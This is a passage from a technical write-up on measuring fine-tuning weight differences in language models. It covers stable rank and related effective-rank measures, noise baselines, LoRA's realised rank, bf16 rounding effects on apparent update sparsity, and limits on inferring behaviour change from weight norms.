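Rudelson and Vershynin (2007), in *Sampling from large matrices*, call this ratio the numerical rank. They wanted to find the strongest directions of a matrix too large to load into memory by randomly sampling its rows, with larger-norm rows more likely to be picked. They proved that, for a given accuracy, the number of rows needed is at most proportional to r log r, where r is the stable rank, whatever the dimensions of the matrix.

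By the inequality between the two norms, the stable rank lies between 1 and the true rank, and it equals the true rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. Multiplying ΔW by a constant changes both squared norms by the same factor, so the stable rank doesn't depend on overall scale, including the factor α/r in a LoRA difference. Stable rank is also the reciprocal of the top direction's share of the energy. For example, if the stable rank is 20, the top direction holds 5% of the energy.

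Small perturbations have little effect on stable rank, unlike true rank. In an earlier example, changing one entry of a rank-one matrix from 1.92 to 1.93 raised its rank to two. Its stable rank rises only from 1 to about 1.0000014. In general, adding a perturbation E to ΔW changes each norm by at most the same norm of E, so

√(stable rank of ΔW + E) ≤ (‖ΔW‖_F + ‖E‖_F) / (‖ΔW‖₂ − ‖E‖₂)

and a matching lower bound has the signs reversed. If the Frobenius norm of E is 1% of the spectral norm of ΔW, the stable rank changes by at most about 4%. A small spectral norm of E is not enough. Take a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 10 and add 999 perpendicular directions with singular values of 1. The perturbation's spectral norm is only a tenth of the original's, but the stable rank rises from 1 to 11.

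Rearranging the definition gives a conversion between the norms:

‖ΔW‖₂ = ‖ΔW‖_F / √(stable rank)

The same formula holds for W, so the relative spectral change equals the relative Frobenius change times √(stable rank of W / stable rank of ΔW). Altaf reports stable rank as a fraction of the largest possible rank, and for Qwen2.5-0.5B the average is 0.178 for the base weights and 0.280 for the difference between the base and released instruction-tuned models. The relative Frobenius change of 7.8% therefore corresponds to a relative spectral change of about 6.2%. This is an approximation because the figures are averages over many matrices.

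### Four other measures

Let pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) be the share of the energy in direction i. The table defines the five measures and gives their values for a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of singular values that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 1,000 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 986 |
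| 90% energy rank | smallest k for which p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.9 | 891 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …) | 110 |
| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 11 |

The cutoff for the threshold count here is 1% of σ₁, or 0.1, and every singular value is above it. The count depends heavily on the cutoff and would be 1 if the cutoff were 11% of σ₁.

Roy and Vetterli proposed the entropy effective rank in 2007. It divides each singular value by the sum of them all and takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly they are spread. The result is k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In the example, the singular values add up to 1,009, so the strongest direction has a share of 10/1,009 and each of the others has 1/1,009. The entropy is 6.894, which gives an effective rank of 986. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model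 Pretraining* (Garbers and Oh, 2026) applies the same formula to the whole weight matrices of eleven GPT-2-style models and finds that the effective rank drops in the last few layers.

The other three measures use the energy, which is 10² + 999 = 1,099. Reaching 90% of it, or 989.1, takes the top direction, which contributes 100, and 890 of the others, which contribute 1 each, so the energy rank is 891. The participation ratio is 1,099² / (10⁴ + 999), or about 110. The stable rank is 1,099/100, or about 11.

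This matrix has a stable rank of 11, but its top eleven directions hold only 10% of the energy, and nothing distinguishes the eleventh direction from the twelfth. A stable rank of 11 therefore does not mean that eleven directions contain most of the change.

No direction holds more than p₁ of the energy, so reaching 90% takes at least 0.9/p₁ directions, which is 0.9 times the stable rank. A matrix with a high stable rank therefore has no good low-rank approximation, but a matrix with a low stable rank may not have one either, as the example shows. The participation ratio always lies between the stable rank and its square, which are 11 and 121 in the example.

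The measures also differ in how much computation they need. Stable rank needs only the Frobenius norm and power iteration to estimate the spectral norm. The participation ratio equals ‖ΔW‖_F⁴ / ‖ΔWᵀΔW‖_F², which takes one matrix multiplication and no decomposition. The entropy effective rank normally requires every singular value.

The name a paper uses doesn't reliably identify the measure. Rudelson and Vershynin's "numerical rank" is the stable rank, but Altaf uses the same name for a count above a cutoff. "Effective rank" can mean the entropy measure or, more loosely, any of the others.

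### The Rényi family

The participation ratio and stable rank belong to a family of measures based on Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon entropy. For an order s, the family's formula is

R_s = (p₁^s + p₂^s + …)^(1/(1−s))

At s = 0, every nonzero share contributes 1 to the sum, so R₀ is the true rank. At s = 2, the formula gives the participation ratio. As s grows without limit, p₁^s dominates the sum and the exponent s/(1−s) approaches −1, so the formula approaches 1/p₁, the stable rank. At s = 1, the exponent is undefined, but the formula's limit as s approaches 1 is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the energy shares.

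For the worked matrix, R_s is 1,000 at order 0, 723 at order 1, 110 at order 2, 36 at order 3, 15 at order 8 and 11 in the limit. R_s falls with order because raising the shares to a higher power reduces the small ones by a larger factor than the large ones. At order 2, the strong direction contributes 10,000 times as much to the sum as each weak direction, so it contributes more than all 999 combined.

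The entropy effective rank is 986, while the order 1 measure gives 723 for the same matrix. Roy and Vetterli's formula for the entropy effective rank uses shares of the singular values, whereas order 1 uses shares of their squares. Squaring lowers the result because it widens the gap between strong and weak directions. The entropy effective rank is outside the family, as are the threshold count and energy rank, although the threshold count closely resembles order 0.

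For any matrix, R_s never increases with s, so the participation ratio can't be smaller than the stable rank. Finding that it is larger is therefore not evidence about fine-tuning. To learn something from these values, Altaf compares each with the value of the same measure on noise.

### High rank and concentrated at once

Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that full fine-tuning makes high-rank changes. They used the 90% energy rank, and Altaf describes their result as a rank 10 to 100 times larger than typical LoRA ranks. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites the same factor but doesn't mention the measure. The measure matters because the worked matrix has a 90% energy rank 56 times a LoRA rank of 16, even though one of its directions is ten times as strong as any other.

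The energy rank is a sensible way to judge what rank a LoRA difference would need to copy a full one, because keeping only the strongest k directions gives a squared error exactly equal to the energy left out. But the energy rank treats errors of the same size as equally bad, whatever their effect on the model's answers. Borodin and colleagues could drop many weak directions from their larger models without measurable harm.

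Biderman and colleagues also compared the singular values of a fully fine-tuned matrix with those of the pretrained matrix plus Gaussian noise. The two sets looked alike, so they concluded that the fine-tuned matrix was not unusual. However, comparing whole matrices could easily miss a strong direction in ΔW because, by Weyl's inequality, a small ΔW barely changes the large singular values of W.

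*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported even higher ranks for reinforcement learning, a term it uses to include preference methods such as DPO. On average, the rank of the weight differences was 99.8% of the maximum for a model trained with DPO and 99.2% for one trained with KTO, another preference method. For models trained with the reinforcement-learning methods PRIME and GRPO, it was 99.5% and 99.4% respectively. Yet across the released models in the study, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed by more than 0.00001.

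A sparse change can have full rank. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix has one nonzero entry in each row and a rank of 1,000. The high ranks do show that the changed weights are not confined to a few rows or columns, because the rank would then be low. They do not show how evenly the change is spread over directions. Altaf points out that Mukherjee and colleagues do not state their cutoff for counting a direction towards the rank. With the usual software default in 32-bit arithmetic, a direction of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would count if its singular value were at least 0.05% of the largest.

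Altaf applied all five measures to the same weight differences. Altaf used the difference between two random initialisations of the same model as noise, since that difference contains nothing learned. The table shows each measure for instruction tuning (SFT) of two small models, as a fraction of the largest possible rank, averaged over the attention and feed-forward matrices.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-0.5B, SFT | Qwen2.5-0.5B, noise | SFT below noise by | SmolLM2-360M, SFT below noise by |
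|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 5% |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 17% |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 33% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 78% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 93% |

Judged by the threshold count alone, SFT changed the Qwen model almost as diffusely as noise would, which was Altaf's impression at the start of the project. The stable rank of the same weight difference is 4.5 times below that of noise. Both results are correct because the difference has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The tail holds most of the energy, and nearly all of its directions pass a 1% cutoff.

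A stricter cutoff lowers the count considerably. When only singular values above 10% of the largest are counted, the Qwen difference has 79% of full rank and noise has 96%. For SmolLM2-360M, the SFT difference has 46% and noise again has 96%.

Stable rank has its own weakness, since it depends heavily on the strongest direction. In the worked matrix, removing that direction would raise the stable rank from 11 to 999. Altaf tried this on the Qwen SFT difference, and its stable rank rose only from 0.097 to 0.126, compared with 0.440 for noise treated the same way. The concentration is therefore not due to a single outlier. Altaf found a similar pattern in thirteen released pairs of models, whose threshold counts were 91% to 99% of the maximum but whose stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise.

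Averages over a whole model hide large differences between matrices. Converting Altaf's fractions into numbers of directions for the Qwen SFT run gives:

| Matrix | Largest possible rank | Stable rank, SFT | Stable rank, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 896 | 29 | 226 |
| Key | 128 | 8 | 69 |
| Value | 128 | 32 | 68 |
| Output | 896 | 51 | 225 |
| Gate | 896 | 57 | 441 |
| Up | 896 | 65 | 441 |
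| Down | 896 | 125 | 442 |

The value matrices are about half as spread out as noise, and the query and key matrices are about an eighth as spread out. Noise itself is well below the largest possible rank, because even a random matrix is stronger in some directions than in others.

The top direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise, a ratio of 6.6 before rounding. The average stable rank, however, is only 4.5 times lower than for noise. For a single matrix, the two ratios would be equal. They differ here because averaging the energy shares gives more weight to the most concentrated matrices. In the table, the key matrices have a mean stable rank of 8, which implies that the top direction holds at least 12% of their energy on average.

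### Nominal and realised rank in LoRA

In LoRA, the developer chooses the nominal rank r, which sets only the maximum rank of the update BA. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping tested how much of this limit the trained update uses. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large on three tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with nominal ranks from 1 to the full width of the layer. They kept the initialisation, optimiser, batch size and training budget fixed, and chose the best learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² for each setting. The stable rank of BA grew much more slowly than r and stayed within a narrow range.

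In *PoLAR*, Lion, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Llama-2-7B, with LoRA on commonsense reasoning tasks at nominal ranks of 4 to 32. The stable rank rarely exceeded 2, and in one feed-forward down matrix with r = 32 it was 1.06. They also measured the r = 16 adapters that Hu and colleagues had released for DeBERTa-XXL, another language model. For most tasks, the median stable rank was between 1.30 and 1.40.

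A stable rank of 1.06 means that one direction holds 94% of the energy, so the 90% energy rank is 1. Unlike the full fine-tuning differences, this LoRA difference is close to rank one. Each row of ΔW contains the changes to one output unit's input weights, and here nearly every row points along v₁ or directly away from it. Even so, if the other 31 directions shared the remaining energy equally, the threshold count would be 32 and the entropy effective rank about 14.

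The limit on rank does not by itself cause this concentration. If B and A were random Gaussian matrices with a width of 4,096 and r = 32, their product would have a stable rank of about 25.

Part of the explanation may be that LoRA multiplies two trained matrices, B and A. Suppose that each has singular values of 2 and 1, and that their strong directions line up. Each has a stable rank of 1.25, but BA has singular values of 4 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.06. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested the effect of this multiplication by freezing A with all its singular values equal to 1 and training only B, so that BA had the same singular values as B. Strong directions unlike any in the base matrix became much rarer in the fine-tuned weights.

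Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Batra, in *Spectral Dynamics of Low-Rank Adaptation*, offer a theory of how this develops during training. They study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, and find that the singular values of the LoRA difference grow approximately as

σᵢ(t) ≈ λᵢ tanh²(λᵢt/√2)

where t is training time and the λᵢ are the singular values of the ideal weight difference. Strong directions grow first, and any surplus ones shrink to zero. If λ is 2 and 1, the singular values at t = 0.5 are about 0.74 and 0.12, which gives a stable rank of 1.02. With enough training, it rises to 1.25.

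The theory therefore predicts that stable rank rises as the weaker directions catch up. But Lion and colleagues found that LoRA's stable rank stayed roughly constant in the fifth layer of Llama-2-7B during training. This may be because the ideal difference was itself close to rank one, or because gradient flow is a poor model of training with practical optimisers.

The scaling factor α/r also affects how much of the nominal rank LoRA uses. It cancels out of the stable rank of a finished weight difference, but it changes the gradients during training. In the rank sweep of *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, which holds α at 32, the factor falls from 4 at r = 8 to 0.25 at r = 128. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2023) argues that dividing by r makes gradients collapse at high ranks, so that a large r performs no better than a very small one.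 It proposes α/√r instead, which shrinks more slowly as r grows.

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured how α affects the entropy effective rank, using RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on MultiNLI. With r = 768 and α = 2r, the effective rank appeared to be above 100 in every matrix. Lowering α to 8 at the same r kept it consistently below 50, and high nominal ranks often gave about the same effective rank as r = 8 or 16. Full fine-tuning was consistently above 400. These figures are not comparable with the stable ranks of 1 to 2 from Lion and colleagues, because the entropy measure gives much more weight to weak directions than stable rank does.

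Lion and colleagues designed PoLAR to make better use of the nominal rank. It represents the difference as ΔW = XΘYᵀ, where X and Y each have perpendicular columns of length one, and Θ is an unrestricted r-by-r matrix. During training, a penalty keeps the columns of X and Y close to perpendicular. In the layer where LoRA had a stable rank of 1.06, PoLAR reached 5.49 with the same data and nominal rank. PoLAR's stable rank also increased with r and, in most layers, during training.

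It is less clear whether a higher stable rank is better. Lion and colleagues consider LoRA's low stable rank a waste of capacity, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of such methods, agrees. On Llama-2-7B with r = 32, PoLAR averaged 73.7% accuracy over eight tasks and LoRA 72.2%. PoLAR was no more accurate than LoRA on the two tasks where it did not raise the stable rank, which supports their view. But about three quarters of the total gain came from one task, WinoGrande, where accuracy rose from 72.6% to 82.0%. The average gain on the other seven was 0.4 percentage points. PoLAR's learning rate was also ten times LoRA's.

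Awofeso and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that LoRA works well because it stays effectively low-rank. In their experiments, validation accuracy was high while the stable rank of W + ΔW stayed close to that of the base matrix W, and accuracy fell once the difference passed a threshold that depended on the task and model. But a small ΔW has little effect on the stable rank of W + ΔW, even if ΔW has high rank. Crossing the threshold therefore required a fairly large ΔW, and its size, rather than its rank, may have caused the drop in accuracy.

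The two groups measured different matrices, so their results don't contradict each other. But PoLAR shows that the realised rank depends on how one parameterises and trains ΔW, even when the base model, data and nominal rank are the same. A stable rank near 1 in a LoRA difference is therefore weak evidence that the task needs only one direction.

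## Baselines and measurement errors

In Altaf's instruction-tuning run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the weight differences of the value matrices have an average stable rank of 25% of the maximum. A random matrix the size of a query matrix also has 25%, but one the size of a value matrix has about 53%. A stable rank of 25% can therefore mean pure noise in a query matrix but a fairly concentrated change in a value matrix. To interpret a stable rank, researchers need a noise baseline, which is the stable rank of a random matrix of the same shape. They can also get the weight difference itself wrong by subtracting the wrong base model or losing part of the change to rounding.

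### The noise baseline

Let G be an m by n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance one. Each squared entry averages one, so ‖G‖_F² is close to mn. If the matrix is large, its largest singular value is close to √m + √n, a result known as the Bai–Yin limit. The ratio of the squared norms is then

stable rank of noise ≈ mn / (√m + √n)²

A different variance would multiply both squared norms by the same factor, so it cancels out.

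In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a query matrix is 896 by 896. The formula gives 802,816 / 3,584 = 224, which is 25% of the largest possible rank. A gate matrix is 4,864 by 896, which gives

4,358,144 / (69.7 + 29.9)² ≈ 439

or 49% of 896. For the 128 by 896 key and value matrices, the result is 67, or 53% of 128. Altaf compared these predictions with the difference between two random initialisations of the model, and they agreed to within one percentage point for every shape.

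The baseline, as a share of the largest possible rank, depends only on the ratio of the matrix's two dimensions. It is 25% for any large square matrix and approaches 100% as the matrix gets longer and thinner. The average baseline therefore varies with the mix of matrix shapes in a model. For example, it is 43% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 34% for OLMo 2 1B.

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes how unevenly a random matrix stretches different directions. If the entries of a large matrix are independent random numbers with equal variance, a histogram of its squared singular values comes close to a fixed curve with sharp ends. The shape of the curve depends only on the ratio of rows to columns, and the entries need not be Gaussian. With variance one, the singular values of a 4,864 by 896 matrix run from about 40 to 100, and those of an 896 by 896 matrix from nearly 0 to 60.

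A second test is to count the singular values of ΔW that lie well above the upper end of the curve. Noise with the same Frobenius norm would almost never produce one. Altaf found an average of 22 to 243 per matrix in the thirteen released pairs, so none of these weight differences looks like pure noise.

A LoRA difference needs a different baseline because its rank can't exceed r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the formula gives a stable rank of 1,024, which no LoRA difference with r = 32 could reach. A fairer baseline is the earlier figure of about 25 for the product of two random thin matrices.

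### The pretrained weights as a reference

Any matrix with some structure is far from noise, so being far from noise does not make a weight difference unusual. The pretrained weights are a stricter baseline. Their average stable rank is 17.8% of the maximum in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14.0% in SmolLM2-360M, compared with 44% and 35% for noise. The weight differences from Altaf's SFT, Wikipedia and code runs were even more concentrated, with stable rank 46% to 48% below that of the pretrained weights on Qwen and 75% to 86% below on SmolLM2.

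The gap in stable rank between the weight difference and the pretrained weights varies by matrix type. In the Qwen SFT run, the up matrices have a stable rank of 65 for the weight difference and 217 for the pretrained weights, and the query matrices have 29 and 52. There is little or no gap for the gate matrices (57 and 64) or the down matrices (125 and 121).

The weight differences of released models are not always more concentrated than the pretrained weights. The difference between Qwen2.5-0.5B and its official instruction-tuned version has a stable rank of 28% of the maximum and is less concentrated than the weights it modifies. Altaf does not know why. Every fine-tuning difference in the study is still more concentrated than noise.

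### A difference from the wrong parent

The OLMo 2 1B case shows that a weight difference can look highly structured even when it is meaningless. The SFT checkpoint has a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main version of the base model, which is the obvious baseline for it. Altaf concludes that the two do not share an initialisation.

The true parent comes from mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that the developers ran three times. The checkpoint with a cosine of 0.995 is the final one from the third run. The other two runs, described as exploratory in the model card, reach 0.991. For the 1B model, the developers used only the third run, so Altaf took that run's final checkpoint as the base.

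Subtracting the main version from the SFT model gives a difference with a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum. Subtracting the true parent gives 8.0%, and noise has 33.6%. The difference from the main version is 4.4 times more concentrated than noise, so it would look like a plausible fine-tuning difference to anyone who checked only the stable rank.

If two unrelated trained matrices have the same Frobenius and spectral norms, the squared Frobenius norm of their difference is about twice that of either matrix. Their strongest directions are unlikely to line up in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so the spectral norm of the difference stays close to that of one matrix. The stable rank of the difference is then about twice that of an ordinary trained matrix, which is still far below that of noise. This low stable rank comes from pretraining, not fine-tuning.

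A large relative difference can suggest that the parent is wrong, since unrelated weights of equal norm differ by about 141% of that norm, far more than the true OLMo pair. But it does not prove it, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B moved even further from its real base.

The cosine between two models' weights is a more reliable sign of shared ancestry. The three code and mathematics specialists have cosines of 0.20 to 0.60 with their bases. If unrelated weights behave like independent random numbers, the typical cosine is one divided by the square root of the number of weights, or about 0.0005 for a single 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. Even a cosine of 0.20 is strong evidence of shared ancestry. A cosine near zero is weaker evidence against it, since reordering the units of a feed-forward block can also bring the cosine near zero.

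### Changes lost to rounding

Most released models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with 8 significant bits. Between each power of two and the next, bf16 has 128 evenly spaced values, so the spacing grows with the size of the number. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where the spacing is about 0.00012. Rounding to the nearest value erases any step smaller than half the spacing, or about 0.00006. A training step of 0.000001, typical of reinforcement learning, is about 60 times too small to change the stored weight.

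If the training program keeps its weights only in bf16, each such step is lost to rounding and the weight never changes, even if every step points the same way. The usual remedy is to keep a master copy of the weights in float32, which has 24 significant bits and a spacing of about 0.000000002 near 0.02. The program adds each step to the master copy, where small steps can add up, and rounds to bf16 only to compute the model's output. *Draw Once* (2026) explains that the bf16 value of a weight stays the same until the accumulated change exceeds half the bf16 spacing. For the weight of 0.02, that takes about 62 steps in one direction.

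Altaf's first runs kept no master copy of the weights. Between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, so the measured ΔW was mostly the result of rounding. When Altaf repeated the runs with float32 weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

The loss depends strongly on the learning rate. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B without a master copy at three rates:

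| Learning rate | Weights that never moved |
|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90–91% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 36–46% |

At the two lower learning rates, the same recipe with a master copy of the weights moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far as training in pure bf16 did. Pure bf16 training therefore distorts the Frobenius norm of the weight difference as well as its rank.

Even a model trained with a master copy loses small changes when the developer saves it in bf16. In Altaf's measurements, 39% of the entries of ΔW are exactly zero for the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, and 52% for the reinforcement-learning stage. The share is 14% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and between 1.5% and 3.1% for the other instruction-tuned models.

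Shiromani tested where the zeros in the DPO stage come from by repeating the developers' published recipe twice with float32 master weights. After rounding to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to the SFT model's, compared with 47.9% for the released DPO model. The zeros therefore come from bf16 storage, not from training that left half the weights unchanged. Altaf's figure is lower, at 39%, possibly because it excludes the embeddings. In the weight differences of three other released DPO models, from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, bf16 storage sets 67% to 79% of the entries to zero.

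Rounding to bf16 also distorts the changes it doesn't erase, because it replaces a small change with a whole step of the bf16 spacing. The typical error from rounding a weight is 0.11% to 0.23% of its size, while the total change is only 0.4% in the OLMo DPO stage and 0.3% in the reinforcement-learning stage.

To find out how much of each difference rounding could explain, Altaf simulated the rounding errors of both checkpoints in each pair and took the largest singular value of the resulting error matrix. By Weyl's inequality, rounding alone cannot produce a direction with a larger singular value. Only 13% of the directions in the DPO difference and 3% in the reinforcement-learning difference exceed this limit, compared with at least 91% for most other pairs. The simulation somewhat overstates the effect of rounding because it treats the two errors as independent, whereas a weight that barely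 moves gets nearly the same error twice.

For the two OLMo stages, a threshold count of 91% or 92% of the maximum may therefore mostly reflect rounding error. Their stable rank, just over 1% of the maximum, is more trustworthy because many tiny singular values hardly affect it. Altaf still draws no conclusion about preference training from these stages.

### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

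Rounding is also central to a dispute about how many weights reinforcement learning changes. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that it changes 5% to 30% of a model's weights, whereas SFT changes 85% to 94%. To support this, they repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting model scored 72.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% when all the weights were trained. Two DPO runs with different random seeds also shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

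One proposed explanation is that many weights stay unchanged mainly because the training text is text to which the model already assigns high probability. For example, SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found a simpler explanation for why reinforcement learning's weight updates look sparse. When they repeated their training in float32, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. They concluded that bf16 had hidden the small weight changes that reinforcement learning makes.

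Part of the original figure also came from the definition of "unchanged". For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are closer together than the tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used, so their test misses some real changes. Their appendix shows how much this matters for different models:

| Model and method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ |
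|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B, KTO | 71.8% | 96.0% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 62.6% | 91.4% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, PPO | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GRPO | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Even with the stricter tolerance, more than half of the stored weights in these models are unchanged. A loose tolerance weakens another reported result, that the restricted and fully trained models were identical to within 0.0001. At the peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a weight moving at random would need about 40,000 steps to change by 0.0001, so the untrained model might nearly have passed the same test.

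Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*The Path Not Taken*, 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one of 0.1%. Different bf16 values always differ by more than that, so their test amounts to exact equality. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Raising the learning rate in reinforcement learning removed most of the sparsity.

They agree that bf16 makes the changes look sparser, but argue that it can't be the whole cause. The training program they used accumulates gradients in float32. Reinforcement learning also seemed more likely to change some weights than others. In one layer, five runs from the same base model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same positions. Depending on the matrix type, any two runs had in common 55% to 60% of the positions that either changed, compared with 37% to 47% expected by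 chance.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights of certain layers without changing the model's output. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in those layers and stayed high in the others. They conclude that the structure of the pretrained weights steers reinforcement learning towards updating certain positions.

However, rounding could produce both results without any steering. One of their training setups used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and 1,280 weight updates. If the gradients were pure noise, a weight would typically move by

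10⁻⁶ × √1,280 ≈ 0.000036

A weight near 0.02 has to move by 0.00006 before its bf16 value changes, and about 9% of such weights would move that far. A weight near 0.005 has to move by only 0.000015, and about two thirds of such weights would. Small weights would therefore change most often in every run, whatever the data, so the sets of changed weights would overlap between runs more than chance predicts. Rotating a layer changes which of its weights are small, so it would also remove the overlap. Zhu and colleagues found that changes fell on small weights more often than chance predicts.

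A follow-up supports the explanation based on rounding and learning rates. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO and float32 master weights. At each step, about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same, even though about 99% of the weights had nonzero gradients. Over eight steps, more than 98% of the values stayed the same. A calculation using only the size of the weights and the learning rate predicts that 95% to 98% of the bf16 values will not change in a given step.

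Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate as the main control on how many weight changes survive rounding. They used 3 × 10⁻⁶, and rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable. SFT can use higher rates, such as the 2 × 10⁻⁵ in Altaf's runs, so more of its changes survive. Differences between released SFT and reinforcement-learning models may therefore partly reflect their learning rates.

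The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning changes nearly all the weights, but most of them by too little to show in bf16. Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment with frozen weights still suggests that many of these small changes are unnecessary for the task. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning also changes weights in some positions more than others, apart from the effect of rounding. Comparing the sizes of the float32 changes among weights that started with equal magnitudes could settle this.

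### A measuring procedure

These checks work best in the following order, because an early mistake makes every later number meaningless.

1. Confirm the parentage. Compute the cosine between the two sets of weights. It should be close to 1 for ordinary fine-tuning and can be much lower after long continued training. If it is near zero, look for other versions of the base model and check whether someone has reordered the units.

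2. Match the matrices by name and compare their shapes. Some developers store the query, key and value matrices as one block, or add rows to the embedding table for new tokens. Split or trim these before subtracting.

3. Convert both models to float32, then subtract, and keep all sums in float32 as well. In bf16, a running total of ones stops at 256, because the next available value is 258 and 257 rounds back down.

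4. For LoRA, calculate ΔW from the two thin matrices and include the factor α/r. Adding the result to a bf16 base and subtracting the base again would bring in rounding errors.

5. Treat the embedding table and output head separately. They can change a good deal, and post-training moved the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B by 13%. They can also distort a total. For the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, Shiromani reports a relative change of 0.085% and Altaf 0.4%, perhaps because Shiromani pools all the parameters while Altaf averages over attention and feed-forward matrices.

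6. Count the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero. If there are more than a few percent, find out whether the training used a float32 master copy, and compare the singular values with those of simulated rounding errors.

7. Report each matrix type separately, because an average over the whole model can hide large differences.

8. Put the noise baseline beside every rank value. Generate a Gaussian matrix of the same shape and run it through the same code, which also tests the code, since a large square matrix should have a stable rank of about 25% of the maximum. Where possible, add the value for the pretrained weights.

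## What size and rank say about how much behaviour changed

With the right parent model and a noise baseline, norms and ranks describe a weight difference reliably. Researchers usually want them to describe the model's behaviour too, but two common inferences about behaviour need further assumptions, several of which fail. The first is that a small ΔW means a small change in behaviour. The second is that a low stable rank means a few directions produce most of that change.

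### From one matrix to the whole model

The spectral norm of ΔW limits how much a single matrix's output can change for an input of a given length, so a small norm does mean a small change in that output. But later layers can amplify the change. If thirty layers each enlarge it by 10%, it is about 17 times as large by the end of the network. A bound for the whole model has to multiply together the worst-case amplification of each layer, so it soon becomes too loose to be useful.

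A small change in probabilities can also produce very different text. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 50.1% and another 49.9%, and always picks the likelier one. Their logits differ by only 0.004, so a tiny change in the logits can reverse the choice, and all the text that follows depends on that choice.

### Uneven inputs

Even within one matrix, the norm of ΔW is a poor predictor of its typical effect when some inputs are much larger than others. The mean squared change in output is tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), where C is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs the matrix receives.

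If C = diag(100, 1), the first input coordinate is typically ten times as large as the second. Consider two weight differences, each with a single nonzero entry of 0.1, which is in the first column of one and the second column of the other. Both have Frobenius and spectral norms of 0.1 and a stable rank of 1. The first produces a mean squared change in the output of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the second produces 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Any measure based only on the singular values of ΔW is the same for both, despite this hundredfold difference.

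The attention sink makes real inputs uneven in this way. Choi and colleagues argue that training on images damages a language model's ability to follow exact instructions because changes to the query and key matrices have an outsized effect at the sink, where inputs are largest. Some models rescale each attention head's query and key vectors to a standard size, which removes this dependence on input size. Among the five main pairs of text and image models they compared, the two with this rescaling lost at most 5.4 points on an instruction-following test, while the three without it lost at least 7.9.

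Across six pairs, how strongly each text model's heads concentrated on the sink before any image training had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the later loss. A combined figure that also included how much training disturbed the sink had a slightly lower correlation of 0.89. Six pairs are too few to show which figure predicts the loss better, and the weight changes differed in size. Still, the result suggests that the damage depends heavily on the base model.

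### Rescaled weights

A large ΔW can also leave behaviour unchanged. In the earlier rescaling example, halving the matrices that follow a layer norm changes each of them by 50%, but doubling the layer norm's scaling factors cancels the effect.

Rescaling can also make a meaningful change look small. Suppose a matrix has two columns of length 1, and fine-tuning changes the first by 0.1. The relative change is 0.1/√2, or 7.1%. An equivalent base model has a first column a tenth as long and a scaling factor before it ten times as large. In that model, the same fine-tuning changes the column by only 0.01, a relative change of 1.0%. The change in behaviour is identical in both cases, but the relative change in the weights differs by a factor of seven.

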